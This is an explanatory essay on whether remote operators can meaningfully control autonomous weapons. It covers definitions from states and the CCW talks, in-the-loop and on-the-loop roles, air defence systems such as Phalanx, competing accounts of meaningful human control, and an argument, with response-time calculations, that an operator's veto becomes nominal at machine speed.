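# Can remote operators meaningfully control autonomous weapons?

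## Remote operators and autonomous weapons: the background

The pilot of an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed American drone, may sit on a different continent from the aircraft. The pilot steers it over a satellite link, studies the ground through its cameras and fires its missiles. The US Navy first installed Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that defends warships, in 1980. In automatic mode, the gun itself searches for incoming missiles, picks out the ones that threaten the ship and opens fire, while the operator watches and can stop it.

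The Reaper pilot chooses each target, whereas the Phalanx operator switches the gun on and may then have only a veto, the power to stop an attack that the machine has started or proposed. Phalanx in this mode is an autonomous weapon because, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends only on its critical functions, which are selecting a target and using force against it. A drone that flies itself home after losing its signal but fires only on a pilot's command is still a remotely controlled weapon.

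### Why states define the term differently

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) has one of the broadest definitions of an autonomous weapon. It covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, so a homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous even if nobody can call it back. The operator may also select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but selecting a whole class of target, such as one model of tank, is too broad to make the weapon semi-autonomous. For a weapon that searches for a class of target, people choose a target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as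 a target, and the weapon finds an individual object that fits it.

Other governments require much more of a weapon before they call it autonomous. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve official definitions from states, NATO and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), most of them dating from 2012 to 2020. The table applies seven of these to a Phalanx in automatic mode with an operator who can stop it. The last column is an inference from the wording, except for the United States, whose definition explicitly mentions supervised weapons.

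| State or body | What makes a weapon autonomous | Supervised Phalanx |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2012, kept in 2023) | It selects and engages targets with no further operator intervention | Included |
| ICRC (2016) | It selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Included |
| Norway (2017) | It finds and attacks targets with no operator intervening; highly automatic weapons with tight limits in space and time do not count | Excluded |
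| Netherlands (2017) | It engages targets that match set criteria, and nobody can stop the attack after launch | Excluded |
| France (2016) | It has no human supervision and no link to the chain of command | Excluded |
| China (2018) | It is lethal, free of human control, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate and able to learn | Excluded |
| United Kingdom (2018) | It understands "higher-level intent and direction" | Excluded |

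Part of the explanation is self-interest. Taddeo and Blanchard cite a warning from the UN's disarmament research institute that supporters and opponents of these weapons will each look for a definition that serves their aims. A government that renounces weapons of the British or French kind gives up very little, since nobody has built one, a point also made in the French text. Taddeo and Blanchard grant that a forward-looking definition could let regulation get ahead of technology, but they object that it leaves existing weapons unexamined. The broad definitions are awkward too, because they put a ship's last-resort defensive gun, which navies have used for decades, in the same category as a machine that hunts people. Any rule built on them has to separate the two by other means.

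States have tried to agree on common wording in Geneva, in an expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Much of the argument in 2025 was over whether to add the verb "identify" to the chair's draft, which described systems that can "select and engage" a target (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft from that December, includes all three verbs. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes the worry that the extra verb would narrow the definition, and a new subparagraph meant to address it. If a weapon had to perform all three functions to meet the definition, a manufacturer could escape the rule by assigning identification to another system.

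The group finished its work in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that the agreed characterization depends on what a system "is capable of", and that they had considered and rejected wording based on its purpose or primary function. On that reading, a weapon with an autonomous mode appears to count even if its crew approves every shot. The chair also drew much the same distinction as the Americans between a particular formation chosen by people and a class of objects from which the machine chooses. The group adopted its final report by consensus, according to a later United Nations transcript. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had already called the July draft of the characterization "workable and principled". The American wording may yet change, because a presidential memorandum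 of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive, according to a letter from the US senator Gallego (2026) to the defence secretary.

### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves the attack; the Reaper is the standard example. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it, as Phalanx does in automatic mode. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the individual attack or can stop it. The closest to an established example is the Israeli Harpy, a munition in service since the early 1990s that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it.

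People still have a role when they are "out of the loop". Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), a study for the UN Human Rights Council, describes a "wider loop" in which people programme the weapon's goals and decide when to activate it. Israel has gone further in Geneva, arguing that weapons never decide anything because humans always decide to use them. That is true of the launch, but it doesn't establish how much the person who launched the weapon knew about what it would hit.

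The border between in and on the loop is less firm than the labels suggest. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, use a five-step scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- a person deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack;
- a person chooses from a list of targets that a program suggests;
- a program selects the target and a person must approve the attack;
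- a program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack;
- a program selects the target and attacks with no human involvement.

Bode and Watts classify human approval of an attack as on-the-loop control because, they argue, approval shrinks in practice to a time-limited veto when a system runs at machine speed. *Losing Humanity*, the 2012 Human Rights Watch report that opened the campaign for a ban, defines an in-the-loop weapon as one that uses force only on a human command, so under its definition the same approval is in-the-loop control. The ordinary distinction is still useful for predicting what happens if the operator freezes, looks away or loses the connection, since an in-the-loop weapon then holds its fire and an on-the-loop weapon shoots.

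Human Rights Watch counts a weapon labelled "on-the-loop" as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. Heyns reaches the same conclusion about machines that make decisions too quickly, or on information the supervisor cannot access.

A weapon also doesn't have one fixed position. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can run a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites an interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on each target. The position depends on the mode and the crew's orders, and a commander can change both faster than an engineer can redesign the weapon.

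### Distance in space, in time and in understanding

"Remote" usually means far away, and a Reaper pilot is remote in that sense. Heyns noticed that while drones had already removed people physically from the killing, autonomous weapons would also detach them from the decision to kill. Either time or a lack of understanding can cause that detachment.

Distance in time is the gap between the last human decision and the strike. For the Reaper pilot, it is roughly the flight time of a missile. Whoever launches a Harpy makes the last decision before the target has been detected, perhaps before the enemy has switched the radar on. During the gap, the situation on which the person based the decision can change. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts had spotted twenty minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether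 the original order still covers any one of them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes.

Distance in understanding is the gap between what the operator knows and what the weapon is acting on. An operator may see a symbol marked "hostile" without knowing which sensor readings produced the mark or how often such readings are misleading. Bode and Watts point out that common accounts of air defence assume operators are aware enough of the situation to make a judgement and know enough about how the computer selects and ranks threats to question it. They found that these conditions "are not always met".

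An operator can be physically close to a weapon but remote from its use in time and understanding. A sailor on watch beside a Phalanx is a few metres from the weapon, but may have put it in automatic mode an hour ago and may know about an approaching object only what the screen displays. The Reaper pilot is thousands of kilometres away, but sees the target through a camera and decides at the moment of firing. The camera picture can mislead, so the pilot's understanding may still be poor. Physical distance alone does not determine control, so moving the operator next to the launcher will not by itself restore it.

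### How an air defence system works

Air defence offers the longest record of people supervising machines that can fire on their own. Bode and Watts report that at least 89 states operate such systems. A typical system has radars, launchers, interceptors (missiles or shells), and a command module, where operators sit at the computers and consoles that receive the data.

An engagement begins when a search radar detects an object and the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and course. The computer then classifies the object, using its speed and path to work out what kind of thing it is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The next step is to identify whose it is. Many systems send an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Silence is weak evidence of hostility, because a friendly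 aircraft may have a broken transponder and an airliner does not carry military codes. The system therefore also compares the track with civilian flight paths and with the zones in which its crew may fire, and the operators consult their rules of engagement, the orders that say when they may use force. If several objects look threatening, the command module ranks them by criteria that people programmed beforehand. Finally, the launcher fires, and a fire control radar guides the interception.

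Each step builds on the one before. If the computer has classified a friendly aircraft as a missile, the crew sees an urgent missile threat on the screen and has to work backwards to discover the mistake. Such errors have contributed to some fatal shootdowns.

The modes of operation differ mainly in who releases the weapon:

- **Manual:** the operator authorises the launch and manages the engagement.
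- **Semi-automatic:** the computer carries the work through to a proposed engagement, and a person must approve the launch.
- **Automatic:** the system fires on whatever meets its programmed criteria, unless the operator intervenes.

Even in manual mode, the computer has usually tracked the object before the operator acts, and it may have drawn up the list from which the operator chooses. The operator's role also depends on national procedure. The US Navy, in a description that Human Rights Watch quotes, says Phalanx performs every step from search to "kill assessment" autonomously. Yet Lord Astor of Hever, answering for the British defence ministry in 2014, told Parliament that a person must authorise weapons release on systems such as Phalanx. He did not specify whether that person authorises each burst of fire or a period in automatic mode, and the operator's role is very different in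 the two cases.

### Three duties of the attacker

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, places three duties on whoever plans or carries out an attack. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. It also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack once they can see that the target is civilian or protected, or that the harm would be excessive. These duties rest on people even when a machine carries out the critical functions. Someone must judge, before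 launch or during the attack, whether this target is lawful at this moment. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack bears directly on the veto, since an operator who cannot stop the weapon cannot fulfil that duty.

### Real and nominal control

An operator may have a formal veto over attacks but no influence on what the weapon does, in which case the control is only nominal. Outsiders will find nominal control hard to spot, because a crew that checks and approves a hundred sound proposals leaves the same log as a crew that approves them without looking. The difference appears only when the machine is wrong, and then it depends on whether the operator had the time, the information and the means to act. States and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about what makes human control "meaningful", and that argument rests on the practical question of when an operator's part in an attack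 is real and when it is nominal.

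## What control must include to count as meaningful

On 26 March 2013, Lord Astor of Hever promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, his ministry's doctrine had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for one type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The doctrine described letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without human approval, as "only a small technical step", and said this would be legal if the controlling system properly weighed the law's principles.

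The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), in which the British campaign group Article 36 replied to these two statements. (The group shares its name with the treaty article on reviewing new weapons.) The group pointed out that someone always sets at least some of the parameters of a weapon's mission, so every weapon is under human control in a minimal sense, including the aircraft in the doctrine. It therefore asked the government to commit to meaningful control and explain what that required.

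The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude two cases, which Article 36 described in a background paper for the Geneva talks of April 2016. In one, a machine applies force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness". Article 36 (2015) had already objected to the second case in a briefing on British policy. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, give a starker example, in which a person sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon each time a light bulb comes on. This arrangement would satisfy any rule that required only human approval, because a person fires every shot.

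A definition of meaningful human control must also specify what humans control. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people were using the phrase for control over weapons, over their critical functions and over individual attacks. Article 36 uses it for individual attacks, because duties under the law of war apply to each attack. One attack may involve several shots at several objects, but it must be limited in space and time. Otherwise, a commander could approve a whole campaign as a single "attack" and never again have to judge whether a particular target was lawful.

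### How much the operator must know and do

In 2013 Article 36 asked for information, action and accountability. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's likely effects and the reason the system has proposed a particular object. A person must start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a paper written in partnership with the group, expanded this into four elements:

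- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, and a potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Predictability depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. Article 36 argues that in equally complex environments, letting a weapon operate independently over a larger area or for longer always means less control, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's aims may change. But a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

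Roff and Moyes define the third element loosely. "Timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention may come from "another system, process, or human", so an automatic cut-out could satisfy the requirement. Such a cut-out is sensible for a weapon that works faster than people, but it does not guarantee the operator a usable veto.

Horowitz and Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, based their account of meaningful control on how armed forces already use weapons. They require that operators make informed, conscious decisions; that operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful; and that designers, testers and trainers have made effective control possible. Their main example is a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. Like the person watching the light bulb, the pilot relies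 on sensors and computers for all information about the target. But the pilot combines that information with knowledge of the missile and the wider situation, and can decide not to fire.

They contrast this with a stricter standard proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts. It requires "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", active thought about the target with enough time to deliberate, and a way to suspend the attack quickly. The fighter pilot would probably fail the first requirement, and perhaps all three.

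Part of this disagreement is about what the standard is for. One school, as Horowitz and Scharre describe it, treats meaningful control as a way to ensure that weapons comply with the existing law of war. If so, an operator who knows enough to judge the attack lawful has enough control. The other school treats it as an additional requirement, so that a weapon could comply with every existing rule and still be illegal. Horowitz and Scharre find three problems in the literature that might remain for this new rule to solve: a malfunction for which nobody is accountable, a moral decision that no person has made, and a weapon that is lawful when it works but disastrous when it fails.

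### Whether other limits can make up for a weak operator

An operator is only one means of restraining a weapon. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sorts these means into three groups. Controls on the weapon's parameters restrict what it may attack, where and for how long. Controls on the environment keep civilians and friendly forces out of its way, for instance through an exclusion zone. Controls through human–machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene. Bode and Watts call the corresponding groups the technological, conditional and decision-making elements, but they count time limits as conditional rather than technological.

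Whatever the mix, Boulanin and colleagues want it to give the user reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the particular place where it will operate. The user must also exercise judgement and intent, which means having an effective influence on what the weapon does in that attack. A person who only rubber-stamps the machine's calculation does not meet this second requirement, and they argue that the weapon may then be an autonomous one that only appears to be remotely controlled.

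They also doubt that a single supervisor can watch the weapon, its surroundings and its critical functions at once. They cite a formula from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people a robotic system needs:

N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

Here N_h is the number of humans, N_v is the number of vehicles, and N_p is the number of payloads they carry. The final 1 is a safety officer. One vehicle with one weapon would need three people.

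The groups of measures can partly substitute for one another. A ship under attack from many missiles has to respond faster than a human can, so Boulanin and colleagues would compensate for the operator's limits with stricter controls on the weapon and its surroundings. In some narrow circumstances, they would accept unsupervised attacks by a weapon that targets only objects. A weapon that can attack people would probably always need a human in or on the loop, because a soldier may surrender at any moment.

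Bode and Watts reject much of this trade. They hold that tight limits on the weapon and its surroundings should not outweigh the quality of the decision at the moment of use, and they set three conditions for it:

- The operator understands how the targeting system works and reaches its choices, including its known weaknesses.
- The operator has a sufficient understanding of the situation.
- The operator can scrutinise the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it.

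The operator should also be able to abort the attack. Bode and Watts want treaty law to set the three conditions as hard boundaries, beyond which human control becomes "essentially meaningless". They argue this because air defence crews had difficulty exercising real control even within controlled parameters and environments.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* proposes a graded scheme that falls between these positions. It starts from three purposes that a person in the system must serve: catching failures before they become unlawful attacks, being someone a court can hold responsible, and ensuring that a moral agent makes the decision to use force. The amount of control required depends on the weapon and its use, and increases with the risk. The strictest levels, at which a person deliberates about or chooses each target,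 apply by default. States may agree to exceptions for listed types of weapon, but whoever wants an exception must show that a lower level of control, such as a veto, still serves all three purposes.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) build on an idea from the philosophy of free will called "guidance control". People have guidance control over an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. A driver has this kind of control when he swerves because he sees a child in the road, but not when a seizure jerks his arm.

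Applied to machines, the idea sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires that the system demonstrably and verifiably respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. For example, if people have a reason not to fire on friendly helicopters, the weapon's behaviour should change when the object is a friendly helicopter. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral understanding of what it does, so that its actions can be traced to someone answerable for them.

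Neither condition requires an operator to press a button. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, which applies the theory to cars, explains that classic engineering theories focus on the causal link between controller and machine, whereas tracking concerns whether the machine's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons. The light-bulb operator has a perfect causal link to the weapon but fails on tracking because his reasons don't affect when it fires. A well-designed weapon might meet both conditions with nobody supervising it, provided that someone understood it well enough to answer for it.

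That conclusion will trouble anyone who thinks a person should decide on each attack. It also depends on knowing which reasons count. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians that uses the two conditions, notes that someone must decide whose moral reasons are relevant, and which ones, before tracking can begin. A warship captain's reason to protect the crew may conflict with an airline passenger's reason to be spared. Tracking also requires proof that the machine will respond correctly in situations its designers may never have tested.

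### One operator and a ship's gun

Suppose a warship's close-in gun is in automatic mode, and an operator with ordinary training has a few seconds to veto each engagement. On screen, the operator sees a symbol with a speed and a course. The ship crosses empty ocean, then a strait beneath a civilian air route. Horowitz and Scharre expressly approve of supervised defensive systems like this, which they say at least 30 countries possess. The other verdicts in the table are inferences from the wording of each version.

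| Version | Empty ocean | Busy strait |
|---|---|---|
| ICRAC's 2014 standard | Fails: no time to deliberate | Fails for the same reason |
| Article 36 | Passes if the period in automatic mode is short enough to count as one attack | Doubtful: the commander knows less about what may fly past |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Passes if the crew knows enough to tell when to switch the gun off |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Passes with strict limits on targets, area and time | Fails unless tighter limits keep aircraft out of danger |
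| Bode and Watts | Fails if the operator cannot question the gun's choice in time | Fails, with graver consequences |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes if the gun reliably fires only at missiles and someone answers for it | Fails if the gun would also fire at an airliner |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Passes only if states have agreed an exception for such guns | Passes only if the exception extends to crowded airspace |

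In the empty ocean, the verdicts differ mainly on whether a good decision made beforehand can replace one made at the screen. Horowitz and Scharre hold that humans control such systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding to activate the system and watching for changes in context, and that the operator need not assess each missile. Bode and Watts look instead at the individual engagement, in which the operator has a few seconds and a symbol on a screen to go on.

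Article 36 insists in its 2016 paper that a machine must not go from one attack to the next without a fresh human legal judgement. Whether running a gun in automatic mode for an hour breaks that rule depends on how long one attack lasts. If each burst of fire is a separate attack, it does. Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from that moment. On their reading, the whole hour could be a single attack, and the officer who switched the gun on would have to judge in advance everything that might happen during it.

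Several of these versions of meaningful control depend little on the veto. The gun in the empty ocean might still satisfy Boulanin and colleagues, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, without one. Yet the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty, has cited the human power to override as one reason for not treating Phalanx as a problem. According to Bode and Watts, its other reason is that such systems work within tight parameters in relatively controlled environments and fire at munitions rather than people. If the operator has no time to use the override, only the second reason remains. It is probably sufficient in the empty ocean, but it is much weaker in the strait because the crew no longer controls the environment.

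### Is the standard too vague to enforce?

Critics of the phrase "meaningful human control" object that nobody can break a rule that hasn't been defined. Horowitz and Scharre warn that an undefined standard could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that appears to settle the matter but leaves it open. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, calls the phrase "useless, and potentially harmful, without further refinement" but recommends adopting it with a three-factor test, so the complaint amounts to a demand for a definition. More than a decade after the phrase appeared, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) still describes the concept as relatively vague and contested in law.

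Article 36 replies that critics "miss the point" when they focus on the word "meaningful". It argues that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states agreed on the elements behind the word, and that the phrase was an invitation to do that. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) also credit the phrase with a "constructive ambiguity" that made dialogue easier and let delegates avoid the dispute over defining autonomy. This is a fair defence of a phrase for opening negotiations, but an officer deciding whether to leave a gun in automatic mode needs something more definite.

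Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) helps define meaningful control with questions for officials who review new weapons. Which objects, including people, besides the intended targets fit the target profile? Can the commander limit where and for how long the weapon operates enough to assess what it may do there? What does the system report back, and can the commander deactivate it or change its settings after activation? Engineers and crews can answer most of these questions by testing.

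It is still hard to say how much control is enough. A commander who knows the ground may reasonably send a weapon against a group of fighting vehicles in a confined area. But if the same vehicles are spread over a wider and wider area, at some point the commander no longer knows enough to make a legal judgement. Article 36 concedes that neither existing law nor its own elements fix that point. The law of war already has similar thresholds, since no formula determines when civilian harm becomes "excessive". Reviewers can therefore be confident that the light-bulb operator fails the standard, but reasonable reviewers will disagree about many other cases.

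### Did soldiers ever have this much control?

Strict versions of the standard seem to require a kind of control that has seldom existed in war. Horowitz and Scharre observe that soldiers have fired without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and a catapult stone cannot be recalled after launch. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may have had no part in choosing it and may rely entirely on sensors to find it. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof similarly argues that control in military targeting is spread over many people and stages, so looking only at the person who releases the weapon gives a false picture.

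This is a strong objection to ICRAC's demand for full awareness, but a weaker one to the moderate versions. Article 36 explicitly disclaims "absolute control" and accepts that people use weapons under uncertainty. The catapult also differs from an autonomous weapon because its crew chose where and when the stone would land, even if they aimed badly, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon, as Boulanin and colleagues stress, does not know the specific target or the time and place of the strike.

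A weapon can be unacceptable even after long use. Landmines are among the oldest and crudest autonomous weapons. Armies tried to control their effects with fences and warning signs, but Boulanin and colleagues judge that these failed to protect civilians, and a 1997 treaty prohibited anti-personnel mines. Horowitz and Scharre argue that a definition of meaningful control is impractical if it rules out weapons that armed forces now use without controversy. That is shrewd advice about what states will sign, but as a test of whether an operator has control, it assumes that present practice is sound. Bode and Watts dispute this assumption. In their view, using air defence systems for decades has quietly led governments to accept a smaller human role as normal.

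### Control, judgement or command

Some would replace the word "control" rather than "meaningful". The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". The argument for "judgment" is that it names what the light-bulb operator lacks, since he controls the trigger completely but exercises no judgment. The argument for "command" is that it puts responsibility on the officer who plans and orders the attack, and commanders have never operated every weapon themselves.

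Article 36 answers that it does not reject judgement, and that control is how people apply their judgement to the machine. A remote operator may launch a weapon after careful thought, then learn that civilians have entered the area. If the operator cannot stop the attack, they have shown excellent judgement but have no control. "Command" has a different weakness. An officer who sends a squad into a building relies on soldiers who will look at the people inside and may hold their fire. A weapon that follows a target profile makes no such second judgement, so whoever gives the order has to get more right in advance.

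A more radical objection is that requiring human control can make matters worse. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, argues that such control is sometimes impossible, and sometimes "an illusion that distracts us from other solutions". Its example is ship self-defence systems in autonomous mode, which must react at superhuman speed and may work less well with a person in the loop. The argument is persuasive for the gun in the empty ocean, where requiring approval of every shot could sink the ship. In such cases, it is a reason to stop counting the veto as a safeguard and to rely openly on limits to where and when the crew may use automatic mode. But the argument does not justify using the same mode in the strait, where a wrong shot could bring down an airliner and the person at the screen may have only seconds to prevent it.

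## How much time the operator has, and Grut's argument about the veto

An operator can veto an attack only during the decision window, which runs from when the operator first sees the target to the last moment the operator can approve or stop the attack. In *The Challenge of Autonomous Lethal Robotics to International Humanitarian Law* (2013), Chantal Grut argues that this veto becomes unrealistic as speed and complexity rise. If she is right, some weapons that armed forces describe as supervised have only nominal supervision.

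Bode and Watts cite P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) for the point that automatic mode reduces the operator's role in the Patriot, an American air defence missile system, to a veto. Grut goes further and questions whether the operator can use even that veto.

### The argument step by step

Other writers supply evidence for most of the reasoning that leads to Grut's conclusion. The steps below are a reconstruction, and the wording is not hers:

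1. A veto exists so that a person can prevent a mistaken or unlawful attack that the machine would otherwise carry out.
2. It works only if the operator recognises the mistake and acts before the decision window closes.
3. People need some minimum time to recognise a mistake, and training and better screens can reduce it only so far.
4. Faster weapons and faster threats shorten the window, while more objects and more complicated software give the operator more to check.
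5. Eventually the checking takes longer than the window lasts, and the veto no longer affects what the weapon does.

The veto matters even to people who favour autonomous weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught law at the US Naval War College, argue against a ban in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They write that the only substantive difference between supervised systems such as Patriot and fully autonomous ones is that a human carefully monitors the supervised systems and can override them. If that person cannot override the weapon in time, then by Schmitt and Thurnher's own account the two categories do not differ in substance.

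In the Second World War, naval gunners kept enemy aircraft in their sights by hand while an automatic gunsight corrected for the target's movement. Bode and Watts date the weakening of human control to the supersonic aircraft and more advanced missiles that followed. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles. Navies concluded that their defences reacted too slowly, and the US Navy developed Phalanx. In 2019 the director of the US Missile Defense Agency, Vice Admiral Jon Hill, said that at present speeds there was "no other answer" than to use artificial intelligence. Bode and Watts observe that if people could work at machine speed, there would be less pressure to automate. The speed that creates this pressure is also a reason to doubt that a person can supervise the machine.

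Schmitt and Thurnher accept this premise about speed. They expect future combat to move so fast that operators "will simply be unable to keep up", and they think this will help push the United States to take humans out of the loop for lethal decisions. They cite a prediction in a 2009 US Air Force plan that by 2047 technology could shorten the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to microseconds or nanoseconds. Supporters and critics of these weapons therefore largely agree that the veto is losing its value, but disagree about whether to slow the weapon down or do without the veto.

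Complexity also makes control harder. Singer quotes Thomas Adams, a retired US Army colonel, who warned that advanced weapons might "create an environment too complex for humans to direct". Bode and Huelss (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, ask whether a person can meaningfully supervise the Russian S-400, an air defence system that can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage 36 at once. They also argue that a veto is worth less when the operator cannot work out how an algorithm reached its result, which is a problem even when there is plenty of time.

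### What a useless veto means for the law

The duty to cancel or suspend a mistaken attack has little practical effect when a weapon works too fast for anyone to notice the mistake. Civilians must then rely on whoever decides to switch the weapon on to foresee errors that a supervisor could otherwise have caught.

A useless veto doesn't necessarily make the weapon illegal. Schmitt and Thurnher distinguish the law on weapons as such from the law on how people use them. They argue that even a weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers can be lawful where there are no civilians, for example when it attacks tanks in remote desert, or when warships use it on the high seas far from shipping routes. On this view, a useless veto restricts where a commander may use the weapon. Grut's conclusion is therefore a good answer to the claim that a weapon is lawful because a person can stop it, but it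 doesn't bear on whether a particular area of desert is free of civilians.

Schmitt and Thurnher also insist that the law may not hold autonomous weapons to a higher standard than weapons that people operate. A gunner in 1944 also had only seconds, but he chose the aircraft and watched it while aiming, so he was looking at the target for much of the time he spent fighting. The supervisor of an automatic system starts from the machine's conclusion and has the same few seconds to find out whether it is wrong.

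### Reported response times

Bode and Watts collected response times for several of the air defence systems in their study. They define response time as the time a system can take from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. Five close-in systems, which are the last line of defence for a ship or base, take about six seconds: the Crotale, Goalkeeper, Kashtan-M, Pantsir-S1 and Rapier FSC. The S-400, which has a much longer range, takes nine to ten seconds. The Tor-M1, a short-range Russian missile system, reportedly takes as little as eight seconds from identifying the target to launching.

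These figures come from open sources such as manufacturers' material, defence ministries and the specialist press. Bode and Watts warn that their entries are indicative rather than definite, because much about these systems is secret and manufacturers may overstate what their products can do. The figures also describe how fast the machine can go, which is different from how long the operator has. A crew has more time to decide if it doesn't let the system fire at the earliest opportunity, and less if the object appears late on the screen.

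In missile defence, the incoming missile sets the upper limit on the operator's time. Bode and Watts put the range of close-in systems at around 15 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 50 seconds. At 1,700 metres per second, about five times the speed of sound, it takes just under nine. If the defending system needs six seconds, its crew has up to 44 seconds to spare against the slower missile and about three against the faster one. The real margins are shorter, because the interceptor also needs time to reach the missile at a safe distance from the ship. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* likewise says that "mere seconds" can separate radar warning and impact for hypersonic missiles. That is right when the defender detects the missile late, but a radar that can detect it from farther away gives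 more warning.

### A worked example of the decision window

The operator cannot spend the whole window thinking. The system has to display the object, signals have to travel to the operator and back, and the operator has to press a button. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the window is eight seconds and that these steps take 3.5. The operator then has 4.5 seconds to judge one track. With six tracks to judge in the same window, the average is 0.75 seconds each. In general:

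time per track = (window − fixed delays) ÷ number of tracks

The table applies this formula to other windows, always assuming 3.5 seconds of fixed delays.

| Window | One track | Six tracks | Twenty tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds (the five close-in systems) | 2.5 s | 0.4 s | 0.1 s |
| 8 seconds (Tor-M1) | 4.5 s | 0.75 s | 0.2 s |
| 10 seconds (S-400, upper figure) | 6.5 s | 1.1 s | 0.3 s |
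| 60 seconds | 56.5 s | 9.4 s | 2.8 s |

The fixed delays matter most when the window is short. Doubling the window from eight seconds to sixteen would nearly triple the time for a single track, from 4.5 seconds to 12.5. The computer ranks the threats, so real operators would start at the top of its list rather than divide their attention equally. That saves time if the ranking is right. But if the computer has ranked an airliner as an urgent threat among five real missiles, the operator has to find the one wrong entry on a list where everything looks urgent.

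Whether 4.5 seconds is enough depends on what the operator has to check. An operator might confirm in that time that an object is flying fast and straight at the ship. But ruling out an airliner may require checking flight paths or radioing the pilot and waiting for an answer, which is hardly possible that quickly. More time doesn't guarantee a good decision. A Patriot crew had about a minute before shooting down a British jet in 2003, and the crew of the USS Vincennes had about four minutes before destroying an Iranian airliner in 1988.

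### How many weapons can one person supervise?

The example so far has one system and many targets, but a single operator may also have many weapons to supervise. Roboticists call the number of machines one person can handle the fan-out. A simple estimate divides the length of a working cycle by the attention each machine needs during it. If each weapon needs one minute of attention every ten minutes, one operator can supervise at most ten.

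The other half of the work goes undone. In-the-loop weapons then do not fire, which weakens the force. On-the-loop weapons attack without review, and the operator may not know which ones did.

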